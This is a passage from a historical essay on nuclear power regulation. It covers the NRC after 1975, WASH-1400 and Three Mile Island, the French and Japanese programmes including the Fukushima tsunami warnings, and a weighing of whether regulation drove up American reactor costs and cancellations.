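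The NRC opened in January 1975 with the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff, rules and pending work. Its first chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, had been one of the old Commission's last members. Officials promoting reactors could no longer overrule the NRC's safety decisions. The Joint Committee, which had supervised and defended the old Commission for thirty years, lost its powers in 1977. Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with fixed terms to keep it partly independent of the White House. It is now less independent, because the Supreme Court affirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies, as the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* recounts.

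### Rasmussen's odds

Beyea and von Hippel note in *Containment of a reactor meltdown* (1982) that official studies in 1957, 1965 and 1975 all considered what would happen if every safety system failed. For the last, WASH-1400, researchers also tried to calculate how likely that was. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, first for the Atomic Energy Commission and then for the NRC. In its timeline of the subject, the NRC calls it the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment.

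Rasmussen's team broke each accident into smaller failures and multiplied their probabilities. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and each of two emergency pumps fails once in 100 times it is needed. If the pump failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times, and the core melts once in 10 million years. But if one in ten pump failures has a cause that stops both pumps, they fail together about once in 1,000 times, and a meltdown becomes roughly ten times as likely. The estimate therefore depends on how well the analysts anticipate shared causes. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a lighted candle to look for air leaks when he set fire to the insulation around the control cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up.

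The final report, published that October, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary ranked the danger to the public far below that of fires, dam failures and air crashes. Many specialists admired the method, but critics said that the team had missed some routes to an accident and that the body of the report did not support the summary's comparisons. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that Rasmussen had greatly understated the uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, after the industry had been quoting the comparisons for more than three years.

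### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A gauge made it look as if there was too much water, because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank it measured. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators had learned never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted, though nobody knew until years later.

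The containment at Three Mile Island held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. Walker and Wellock report that careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But for several days officials contradicted one another. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and newspapers printed the warning before his staff established that the vessel contained too little oxygen for an explosion. The governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and about 144,000 people left over five days.

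For years the arguments over emergency cooling had concerned the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the accident at Three Mile Island came from a small leak that operators misread. Rasmussen's report, whose summary the NRC had just disowned, had warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than large breaks. By then American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. By Rasmussen's estimate, the chance of a core melting in that time was about 2.5 per cent. The country may have been unlucky, but the estimate was more probably too low.

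President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that preventing another accident like Three Mile Island would require changes in organisation, procedure and, above all, attitudes. The commission found that after years in which no member of the public had been harmed, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction. It concluded that the NRC, with its "present organization, staff, and attitudes", could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

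The NRC had inspectors and reports, but nobody whose job was to study what went wrong at one plant and tell the others. The Kemeny Commission's best evidence of this was an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency water, as later happened at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged his company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. The commission also found that some of the old promotional philosophy survived in the NRC, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept all five and gave the chairman more power. The NRC stationed inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and set up an office to study operating experience.

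### Polls, headlines and hearings

Pollsters asked about reactors much more often than about regulators, and they changed their questions, so no single series covers the whole period. The figures below come from Walker up to 1971, and from Gallup and CBS News after that.

| Date | What people were asked about | Favourable, % | Unfavourable, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1956 | Fear of a nuclear plant in their community ("no fear" counted as favourable) | 69 | 20 |
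| 1967 | A nuclear plant in their area | 62 | not given |
| 1969 | Nuclear power in their area | 50 | 27 |
| Early 1971 | Building a nuclear plant in their area | 44 | 30 |
| 1976 | Whether they would be against a plant within five miles | 42 | 45 |
| July 1977 | Building more nuclear plants to generate electricity | 69 | 21 |
| April 1979 | The same question as in July 1977 | 46 | 41 |
| April 1979 | The same question as in 1976 | 33 | 60 |

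Support for a nearby nuclear plant fell steadily from the late 1960s, but support for nuclear power in general lasted much longer. As late as 1977, after the cooling hearings, the split of the Commission and the Browns Ferry fire, more than two thirds of Americans approved of building more plants. In the poll taken after Three Mile Island, that support fell by 23 percentage points but still slightly exceeded opposition. Another survey that spring found opponents in the majority for the first time.

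The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found an earlier turn against nuclear power in the press and in Congress. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they coded the titles of magazine articles on civilian nuclear power by whether an industry leader would have been pleased to see them. They also classified congressional hearings by tone and committee. Most titles were favourable in the 1950s and unfavourable from the late 1960s. Congress held more hearings over time, their tone became more critical, and they spread from the Joint Committee to many other committees.

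Baumgartner and Jones read this as the collapse of a policy monopoly, in which a small group of officials, legislators and firms controls an issue because outsiders share its favourable view of the subject or take no interest. Within such a group, some facts seem irrelevant, as the warming of rivers did to the Atomic Energy Commission. Once opponents had damaged nuclear power's favourable image, they could take their case to courts, state governments and rival committees, each of which brought more bad publicity. The account fits the events well, but headlines show what editors chose to print, and the 1977 poll suggests that many readers were unmoved. The regulators lost the trust of judges, reporters and members of Congress nearly a decade before they lost that of most of the public.

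### Why good news counted for less

Seaborg's officials complained that a frightening article reached more people than any number of patient replies. The psychologist Paul Slovic later found a similar imbalance in how good and bad news affected trust. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he described asking 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. News of a hidden safety problem or a delayed inspection lowered trust a great deal, while a year without reported problems hardly raised it. The only item that raised it strongly was an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

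Slovic suggested several reasons. Bad news is a definite event, whereas safety consists of days on which nothing happens. People also tend to find sources of bad news more believable, and once they distrust an organisation they discount what it says later. The students were judging invented items, and later researchers found that people who already favour a technology dismiss some of the bad news about it. Even so, the result helps explain why the Commission's films achieved so little, and why it gained less trust by tightening its radiation limits than it had lost by defending them. The item that raised trust in Slovic's study gave residents power over the plant, which the Commission never considered offering.

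### Rival explanations

Americans lost faith in most public institutions in these years. In 1964, 77 per cent told the national election survey that they trusted the government in Washington to do what was right always or most of the time. By 1974, after Vietnam and Watergate, only 36 per cent did, and by 1978 only 29 per cent. A student who heard a Brookhaven scientist debate radiation limits said the scientist sounded good "but we can't believe him", because he worked for the government. This distrust made official assurances less convincing. It cannot by itself explain opinion about reactors, since 69 per cent of Americans still wanted more of them in 1977, when trust in government had already fallen sharply.

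Fear of nuclear weapons explains the timing of the public's loss of trust less well. The dispute over fallout from bomb tests in the late 1950s taught people to worry about radiation, and the first protests against reactors followed it. The publisher of an anti-nuclear book later advertised that "the Hiroshima bomb is alive" in a power plant north of New York. But Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* traces how concern about the weapons faded after 1963. The share of Americans naming nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem dropped from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1964. Reactors were popular when fear of the bomb was greatest and became controversial as that fear receded. Spencer Weart, a historian of nuclear fear, argues that some of the anxiety moved from bombs to reactors, which is possible but hard to test.

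Environmentalism gave critics a larger audience and the law they used at Calvert Cliffs. Environmentalists did not have to oppose reactors, though, because burning coal was visibly dirtier. In a 1970 poll in the state of Washington, 6 per cent strongly opposed nuclear plants, while 38 per cent strongly opposed plants burning coal, oil or gas. The Commission did much to push environmentalists into opposition by refusing to deal with the warm water that reactors discharged, and then by reading the 1970 act grudgingly.

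The Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power is a stronger explanation for the loss of trust, but it did not make the Commission subservient to industry. The safety staff kept reactors out of cities, demanded better pressure vessels and imposed rules that manufacturers disliked. The mandate mattered most when commissioners had to decide what to publish, as with the Brookhaven study. Splitting the Commission ended the legal conflict between its duties, but the Kemeny Commission's findings indicate that the same people carried their old habits into the new agency.

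Secrecy was the most direct cause of the break with informed critics. Pesonen, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the lawyers who questioned witnesses in 1972 could each point to something the Commission had hidden. Most Americans had probably never heard of those cases, and it took a televised accident to change their minds. Openness would also have been risky, because the Commission would have published an estimate of 45,000 deaths from a reactor accident in 1965, just as utilities were choosing their first large reactors. But it had published an estimate of 3,400 deaths in 1957, and in 1960 supporters of nuclear power still outnumbered opponents by more than ten to one.

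## Nuclear power in France and Japan, 1955–2012

In 1974, the US Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. That same year, France began the fastest nuclear building programme in history, and Japan passed laws to pay towns that accepted reactors. Both countries left nuclear safety largely to ministries that also promoted nuclear power. This arrangement did not reliably lead to accidents or widespread protest. France had its largest protests early and no severe accident, while opposition in Japan stayed mostly local until three reactors melted down in March 2011.

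### Engineers who decided first

Members of the state engineering corps, which had built much of the French railway network, ran the two bodies behind French nuclear power. The atomic energy commissariat (CEA), founded in October 1945, answered to no particular ministry. Parliament created the other, the electricity company Électricité de France (EDF), by nationalisation in 1946.

In *Political Designs*, the historian Gabrielle Hecht (2019) shows that CEA officials made much of early French nuclear policy themselves. In 1951 their steering committee chose a type of reactor that could produce plutonium for bombs and set a target of 15 kilograms within five years, although no head of government had yet seriously considered building a bomb. Félix Gaillard, who represented the government on the committee, thought it would be easier to justify 20 billion francs for atomic energy on an industrial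 scale than 3 billion for basic research alone. Parliament approved the plan in July 1952 with very little debate. Nobody mentioned getting electricity from the first reactor until its design was almost final, when an EDF official suggested attaching a small generator.

The CEA and EDF later quarrelled over reactor designs. In 1969 the government let EDF drop the French gas-cooled reactor for an American type cooled by ordinary water. Not Even Past, reviewing Hecht's book *The Radiance of France*, describes this as commercial demands prevailing over national pride. French promoters of nuclear power could therefore correct one another on cost, but neither side argued for fewer reactors.

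### The Messmer plan

When oil prices soared in the winter of 1973–74, France was meeting about 70 per cent of its energy needs with imported oil, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. It had less coal than Britain or West Germany and no North Sea oil. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a large programme of reactors. EDF ordered 16 that year, as many as in all previous years combined.

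Parliament did not vote on the plan. The forecasts behind it came from PEON, an advisory commission drawn largely from EDF, the CEA, the ministries and the manufacturers. Both chambers debated energy often from the mid-1970s but had little effect on policy. Picon cites nuclear power as the most recent example of a French habit of making major technological decisions without consulting the people.

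The programme delivered what its promoters had promised. It produced 44 reactors between 1981 and 1995, according to Vie publique (2023), a government information site. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 per cent in 1974 to about three quarters by 1990. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler (2010) attributes this success to centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation, which kept construction times short. He also found that building costs rose in real terms over the course of the programme, although repetition should have lowered them. Economists who later used official audit figures found a smaller rise.

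The planners were worse at predicting demand. According to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear policy, PEON expected in 1973 that France would use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000, but actual consumption was 303 and 430. EDF cancelled no orders, so France had more nuclear capacity than it needed. Giving an independent critic a say in the forecasts might have saved a good deal of money, but it might also have sacrificed the speed that made the programme succeed.

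### Why the protests did not stop it

In April 1975 Rupert Cornwell, in *Plea for Moratorium*, reported from Flamanville, a Normandy village on EDF's list of possible sites. The local priest had told a worried parishioner that God must have given "an extra helping of wisdom to the engineers of EdF". But that February, 400 scientists had publicly urged people to refuse reactors until they knew the risks.

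The largest confrontation came on 31 July 1977 at Creys-Malville, east of Lyon, where an EDF-led company was building Superphénix, a large breeder reactor. Tens of thousands of people marched towards the site. Police fired grenades, killing Vital Michalon, a physics teacher, and maiming several other people. Construction continued, and the national movement never fully recovered. In *From Resistance to Co-Management*, Sezin Topçu studies how nuclear power's promoters controlled and policed their opponents over four decades. Because of that control, the weakness of French opposition is poor evidence that the public consented.

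Opponents in France also had few ways to stop a reactor. Michael Pollak, comparing France with West Germany, treats the protests as a response to a drastic policy decision. EDF had already signed contracts for dozens of reactors by the time the French movement peaked. In West Germany, an administrative court stopped the reactor at Wyhl in 1977, and in 1978 Austrians voted against opening a finished plant. French campaigners faced a state-owned utility, judges who rarely blocked its work, and a parliament that the government dominated.

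Opponents of nuclear power in France also had few political allies. Hecht places EDF on the left of the coalition that rebuilt the country after the war, and the CEA on the Gaullist side, especially after 1950, so each of the main political camps had its own institution in the programme. The Communist Party and the largest trade union federation supported reactors as public industry. In *The Radiance of France*, Hecht adds that engineers had made reactors a symbol of the country's recovery from defeat and occupation, which made opposition look like a rejection of France's future.

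In *Nuclear Politics* (1990), the sociologist James Jasper objects to explanations that rest only on political and economic structures. France, Sweden and the United States had very similar nuclear policies at the time of the oil crisis but later diverged, and he gives weight to cultural meanings, individual biographies and the discretion of elites in explaining why. He is right that the reactors depended on someone wanting to build them. But an American official who shared Messmer's convictions could not have ordered 16 reactors, because dozens of separate utilities made those decisions. Beliefs therefore mattered more in France partly because of its institutions.

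Opposition had some effect. President François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981, after residents had fought the police for weeks, but kept most of the programme. In 1997 a coalition of Socialists and Greens decided to close Superphénix, which had been out of service for much of its life.

France had no independent nuclear regulator until 2006. From 1973 the safety office belonged to the industry ministry, and many of its technical advisers worked for the CEA. Distrust grew after 1986, when officials played down the fallout from the Chernobyl accident and campaigners set up laboratories to measure it themselves. The government separated the technical experts from the CEA in 2002, and a law of June 2006 created the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, with five commissioners on fixed terms. The mining engineer André-Claude Lacoste, who had run the safety office since 1993,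 stayed on as its first president.

### Japan's safety myth

Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Law of December 1955 aimed to promote atomic energy for the sake of science, industry and living standards, and limited it to peaceful purposes under democratic management. Parliament added a clause on ensuring safety only in 1978, when it also created a separate Nuclear Safety Commission.

Promoters of nuclear power in Japan had to win over a country that the United States had attacked with atomic bombs ten years earlier. In 1954 fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and more than 30 million people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Matsutaro Shoriki, who owned the *Yomiuri* newspaper, helped bring an American Atoms for Peace exhibition to Tokyo in late 1955, which drew more than 300,000 visitors. Weeks later he became the first chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy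 Commission.

*Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares four inquiries into the 2011 accident. The private inquiry traced the lack of preparation to decades of promoting nuclear power as a "dream energy". Officials and companies said foreign accidents were irrelevant because Japanese technology was better, and they avoided evacuation drills for fear that these would alarm people and make new sites harder to find. The belief that a severe accident could not happen became known as the safety myth.

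From 2001 Japan's main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The utilities had far more money and expertise than the agency, and the civil service preferred generalists to specialists. The Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to provide a second check, but the two bodies' responsibilities overlapped and neither was clearly accountable for the result.

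In 1991 a panel of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission left measures against severe accidents to the power companies' judgment. The measures covered internal causes such as operator error, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. Regulators also told the companies they did not have to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification for this.

### The tsunami warnings

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had several warnings about its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea.

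| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Government seismologists say a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima | NISA asks for a simulation, then gives way when TEPCO objects |
| 2006 | TEPCO and the regulators share information that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all electricity | NISA issues no specific instructions |
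| Spring 2008 | A TEPCO contractor calculates waves of up to 15.7 metres | Managers ask for more research |
| 2009 | TEPCO's tsunami engineers propose a team from several departments to plan defences | Managers refuse |
| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO shows NISA its newer estimates | They meet for about 40 minutes |

The 2002 exchange came to light in a compensation suit, according to Kyodo News' *Gov't scrapped proposed Fukushima tsunami simulation 9 yrs before crisis* (2018). TEPCO relied instead on a Japan Society of Civil Engineers method that assumed no such earthquake would occur off Fukushima. *Nuclear industry ignored threat of tsunami on eve of 3/11* reports that this method produced a tsunami estimate of 5.7 metres and that engineers from the power companies had helped draw it up.

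Toshihiro Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, reconstructs the 2008 decision from evidence in later trials. The company's tsunami engineers had begun to study a breakwater and a sea wall. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, asked the civil engineers' society to study the forecast and kept the old design height in the meantime. Makoto Takao, the group's manager, testified that he had "lost heart", and one of his colleagues saw the decision as a way to buy time. Muto's immediate subordinates had also found the estimated tsunami height unrealistic. TEPCO's managers therefore overruled their own specialists, and the regulator did not press them to listen.

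On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9 earthquake cut the outside power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Less than an hour later the tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres, destroying most of the emergency generators and switchgear. Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked three buildings, and about 150,000 people left their homes. Sixty patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications of the evacuation.

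### The parliamentary inquiry of 2012

To investigate the accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed ten experts to the first independent commission it had ever created. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that the disaster was "manmade" and that its direct causes were foreseeable. It described the relationship between NISA and the power companies as regulatory capture, in which an industry in effect controls its supervisor. The companies had used their lobbying federation to resist new rules that might interrupt reactor operations or help opponents in court. TEPCO's internal list of risks included lost public trust and lower operating rates, but not a severe accident.

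The commission also surveyed evacuees, and 10,633 replied. Fewer than 15 per cent of them had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster, and fewer than 10 per cent had been warned that an accident was possible.

Two of the commission's arguments are weaker than the rest. It suggested that the earthquake might have damaged the first reactor before the tsunami arrived, but the other three inquiries considered this unlikely, and later analysis by the new regulator supported them. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed obedience and reluctance to question authority. This is hard to reconcile with the three years Takao's group spent questioning authority, and with the commission's own finding that organisations and regulation were the root cause.

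People still dispute whether better regulation would have prevented the Fukushima accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found that the state was not liable, because a sea wall designed for the 2002 forecast would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that struck the plant. A dissenting judge argued that NISA could also have required watertight buildings. His engineering argument is strong, because keeping the generators and switchgear dry mattered more for the reactors' safety than keeping water off the site.

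The Diet passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority in June 2012, about two weeks before the commission reported. The report therefore cannot have caused the separation, although the public hearings may have helped. The new authority replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission when it opened in September. The Diet must approve its five commissioners, and it is administratively part of the environment ministry. The law also restricted transfers of the authority's staff back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

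By then the public had turned against nuclear power. In a 2009 government survey, about 60 per cent of respondents wanted more of it. By the summer of 2011, about three quarters of those polled by the *Asahi* newspaper favoured phasing it out, and in July 2012 one of the largest demonstrations in decades filled a Tokyo park.

### France and Japan compared

The French record shows that close ties between promoter and supervisor need not end in a severe accident or the defeat of the programme, but it does not show that the ties were harmless. By 2011, Japanese reactors had run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years with one severe accident, counting the three meltdowns together, while French reactors had run for about 1,750 with none. If the French plants had carried the same risk as the Japanese ones, they would still have had about a 30 per cent chance of avoiding a severe accident over that time.

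The documents from Japan are therefore better evidence than the comparison of totals, because they show the regulator dropping a request after a company objected. Even in Japan, the regulatory structure did not determine how each plant fared. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, which answered to the same ministry and agency as Fukushima, was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres but shut down safely because its builders had chosen a site nearly 15 metres above the sea. At Tokai Daini, further south, the operator had recently raised a wall around its seawater pumps, and water got in only where the work was unfinished. Lukner and Sakaki note that the commission called the two plants' escape a "lucky coincidence". That seems unfair to Onagawa, where engineers had insisted on a high site decades earlier. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a bluff of about 35 metres down to 10 before building.

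Reactor design may also have helped France. French plants have larger containment buildings than the oldest Fukushima reactors, and EDF fitted them with filters to clean gas vented in an emergency. Both features would probably reduce the radioactive release in a similar accident, but a French core would also melt if it lost all cooling for long enough. Design cannot explain why Onagawa avoided a meltdown, since its reactors were of the same general type as Fukushima's.

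France had a smaller flood on 27 December 1999, when a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dyke at the Blayais plant near Bordeaux and disabled several safety pumps. EDF already knew that the dyke was too low but had postponed raising it, and local inspectors had asked about the delay a month before. The emergency generators worked and no fuel melted. EDF then strengthened its flood defences, and the safety office, still inside the government, made it review every plant. Nobody can know whether EDF or the safety office would have acted as firmly without the flood.

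## Did regulation stop American nuclear power?

People who want faster technological progress often treat American nuclear power as a warning. They say public fear and overcautious regulators stopped a technology that would have replaced coal, saved lives and cut carbon emissions. Marc Andreessen makes this claim in his manifesto. Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours nuclear power, makes a version that is easier to check. In the institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, he argues that delays increased dramatically after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, that the cost of plants under construction "went through the roof", and that the United States stopped building nuclear plants as a result.

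### Orders before and after the accident

The figures below are totals from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, published by the Energy Department's statistical agency.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Construction permits issued | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| 1965–1969 | 81 | 50 | 0 |
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 59 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 46 | 37 |
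| 1979–2003 | 0 | 2 | 71 |

Orders for American reactors peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to four in 1975. Utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, three months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Those made up 43 per cent of all eventual cancellations, though Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share at 40 per cent. The accident came too late to explain the collapse in orders, but it may explain some of the 71 later cancellations.

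These dates do not rule out regulation as a cause, because the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the hearings on emergency cooling also came before the collapse. But regulators issued 46 construction permits in the four years when utilities placed only 13 orders, so they did not stop the orders by refusing to license plants. If regulation did stop the orders, it did so by making utilities expect high costs and long delays.

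### Slower demand and dearer money

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982 and listed the reasons they gave, often several for one plant. Utilities cited lower forecasts of demand for 52 cancellations, financial constraints for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for 38, but they never gave regulation as the only reason. For 18 reactors, they reported that another source of power had become cheaper.

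Until the early 1970s, utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year or more. By 1981, their forecasts for the next decade ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent, depending on the region. A utility with a peak of 10,000 megawatts would plan for about 19,700 megawatts in ten years if it expected 7 per cent growth, but only 13,400 at 3 per cent, a difference of about six large reactors. Forecasts fell quickly after the 1973 oil embargo. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects, citing worsening finances and lower forecasts, according to a government review quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

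Borrowing also became far more expensive. Typical new utility bonds paid 4.7 per cent in 1965 and 13.4 per cent in 1980. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of labour and materials, paid for in equal amounts at the end of each year. Over six years, interest adds about $125 million at the 1965 rate and $400 million at the 1980 rate. If the work takes ten years, interest at the 1980 rate adds $880 million. Part of the higher rate only made up for inflation. Even so, a delay that a utility could have absorbed in 1965 might have ruined the project in 1980, which is why nobody can neatly divide the blame between regulators and lenders.

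Counting the reasons utilities gave probably understates the effect of regulation, because new rules often raised their costs and lengthened their schedules. The Energy Information Administration made much the same point. Utilities also had good reason to blame events outside their control, because state commissions let them charge customers only for prudent spending. But this gave them as much reason to blame federal regulators as the economy.

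Slower demand can't be the whole explanation either. Utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units over the same period, with about a fifth of the cancelled reactors' capacity. Reactors were more vulnerable because they cost more, took longer to build and had less predictable final costs.

Some of that unpredictability arose because utilities ordered reactors too fast. In the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric sold early reactors at guaranteed prices, lost money on them and then passed the risk to the buyers. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts of reactors by the time the first full-scale plants began to run, so they had little experience for estimating costs. The free-market American Institute for Economic Research (AIER 2026) blames "activist regulation" for overruns and delays,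 but also blames subsidies for encouraging too many designs and a rush to larger plants.

### Why reactors became so expensive

For a 2016 journal article, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. They compared "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the cost per kilowatt nearly tripled over those few years, after inflation. Costs varied enormously among the plants still under construction at the time of the accident.

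Costs rose more slowly in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell steadily. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary published by the Breakthrough Institute, concludes that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. It notes that South Korea imported proven designs and had a single utility that designed, built and ran its plants. It also cites an American exception, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. That plant was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and had the same federal regulator as plants that took twice as long, which suggests that management mattered a great deal.

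Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to almost every step. They argued that leaving out interest hides the cost of slow construction and that the small demonstration plants of the 1950s reveal little about modern ones. The French figures omitted 10 billion euros of engineering and other costs, and with interest the true total was 106 billion euros, not 73 billion. South Korea was the only country whose costs had fallen in the modern era, and its figures came from the utility and had not been independently audited.

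Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is the better guide to whether reactors are inherently hard to build, but an investor has to pay the interest too. The critics have the stronger case on the facts, because the claim that costs need not rise rests heavily on one country's unaudited figures. Costs also rose in France, where the safety office was much less independent, and that is hard to explain if regulators were the main cause. But the critics agree that Three Mile Island brought more regulation and longer construction times, and Lovering and her colleagues are right that the American increase was exceptional.

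The most direct attempt to measure how much regulation raised costs is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They first compared 107 American plants. In three of the four standard designs they studied, the first plant was the cheapest, although builders normally expect repetition to lower costs. They then broke down the rise in cost of one common design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase.

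To find out why, the researchers studied one part of the plant in detail, the containment building, whose cost more than doubled from 1976 to 2017. They used engineering records to assign each change to a likely cause.

| Likely cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety staff and checks interfering with work on site | 30% |
| Other declines in performance on site | 40% |
| Research and changes in design | 30% |

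If the building's cost had risen from 100 to 200, safety interference would account for 30 of the increase, and without it the building would still cost 170. Both advocates and opponents of deregulation have reason to be cautious with this figure, because the building made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's cost and separating the causes required judgement. Safety also influenced the changes that the study attributed to design. Westinghouse made the steel shell about five times thicker so that air could cool it in an emergency, which served both safety and simplicity. The share of the increase traceable to safety in a broad sense is therefore higher than 30 per cent, though the study doesn't establish how much higher.

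Work on site slowed sharply. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40 per cent and the amount of concrete by half, a much steeper decline than in American construction generally. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, which is consistent with the new safety rules having played a large role. But researchers who interviewed workers found that skilled labourers were idle or unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and crews getting in one another's way.

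Two more recent reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, provide a partial test. Regulators approved both their construction and operation in 2012, before the main work began, which removed the old risk that a company would finish a plant and then wait for a licence. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Workers at Vogtle and at a sister project in South Carolina, which its owners abandoned in 2017, placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed.

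The nuclear industry does not put all the blame on regulators. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the lack of new construction starts between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and delays on earlier projects. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favours deregulation, blames recent overruns on heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement. It concludes that at those costs nuclear power could not compete even with a carbon tax.

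### Lives saved and lives lost

Reactors have saved lives where they replaced coal, whose smoke kills through heart and lung disease. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal, with a little gas, would otherwise have supplied the electricity, and applied European death rates per unit of power. Their estimate reflects well on the optimists of the 1950s, even if, without reactors, countries would have used some hydroelectric power instead or consumed less electricity.

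Estimating how many lives were lost because reactors were not built is much harder. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) calculated that further nuclear growth could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions. They start from an official goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 and argue that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the fleet and the innovation that would have made reactors larger.

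The record of reactor orders contradicts the first step, and the goal of a thousand reactors was never realistic. At 1,000 megawatts each, and running as well as American reactors did in 2000, they would have produced about twice the electricity the country generated that year, so most of them would have had no customers.

A more modest estimate starts with the 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by 1982. If all of them had run from 1999 to 2007 as efficiently as the existing fleet, they would have generated about 850 terawatt-hours a year, more than 40 per cent as much electricity as coal did. In 2023, the environmental engineer Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated that pollution from American coal plants killed some 390,000 older people in those nine years. If deaths had fallen in proportion to coal power, the cancelled reactors could have prevented about 170,000 of them.

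That is close to an upper limit for the period, because it assumes that utilities finished every plant and used all the power to replace coal. Many utilities had cancelled plants because they did not need the electricity, and they would not willingly have closed coal plants they had already paid for. The benefit also shrank as companies closed coal plants and fitted others with filters. Henneman estimates that by 2020 coal was causing about 1,600 deaths a year.

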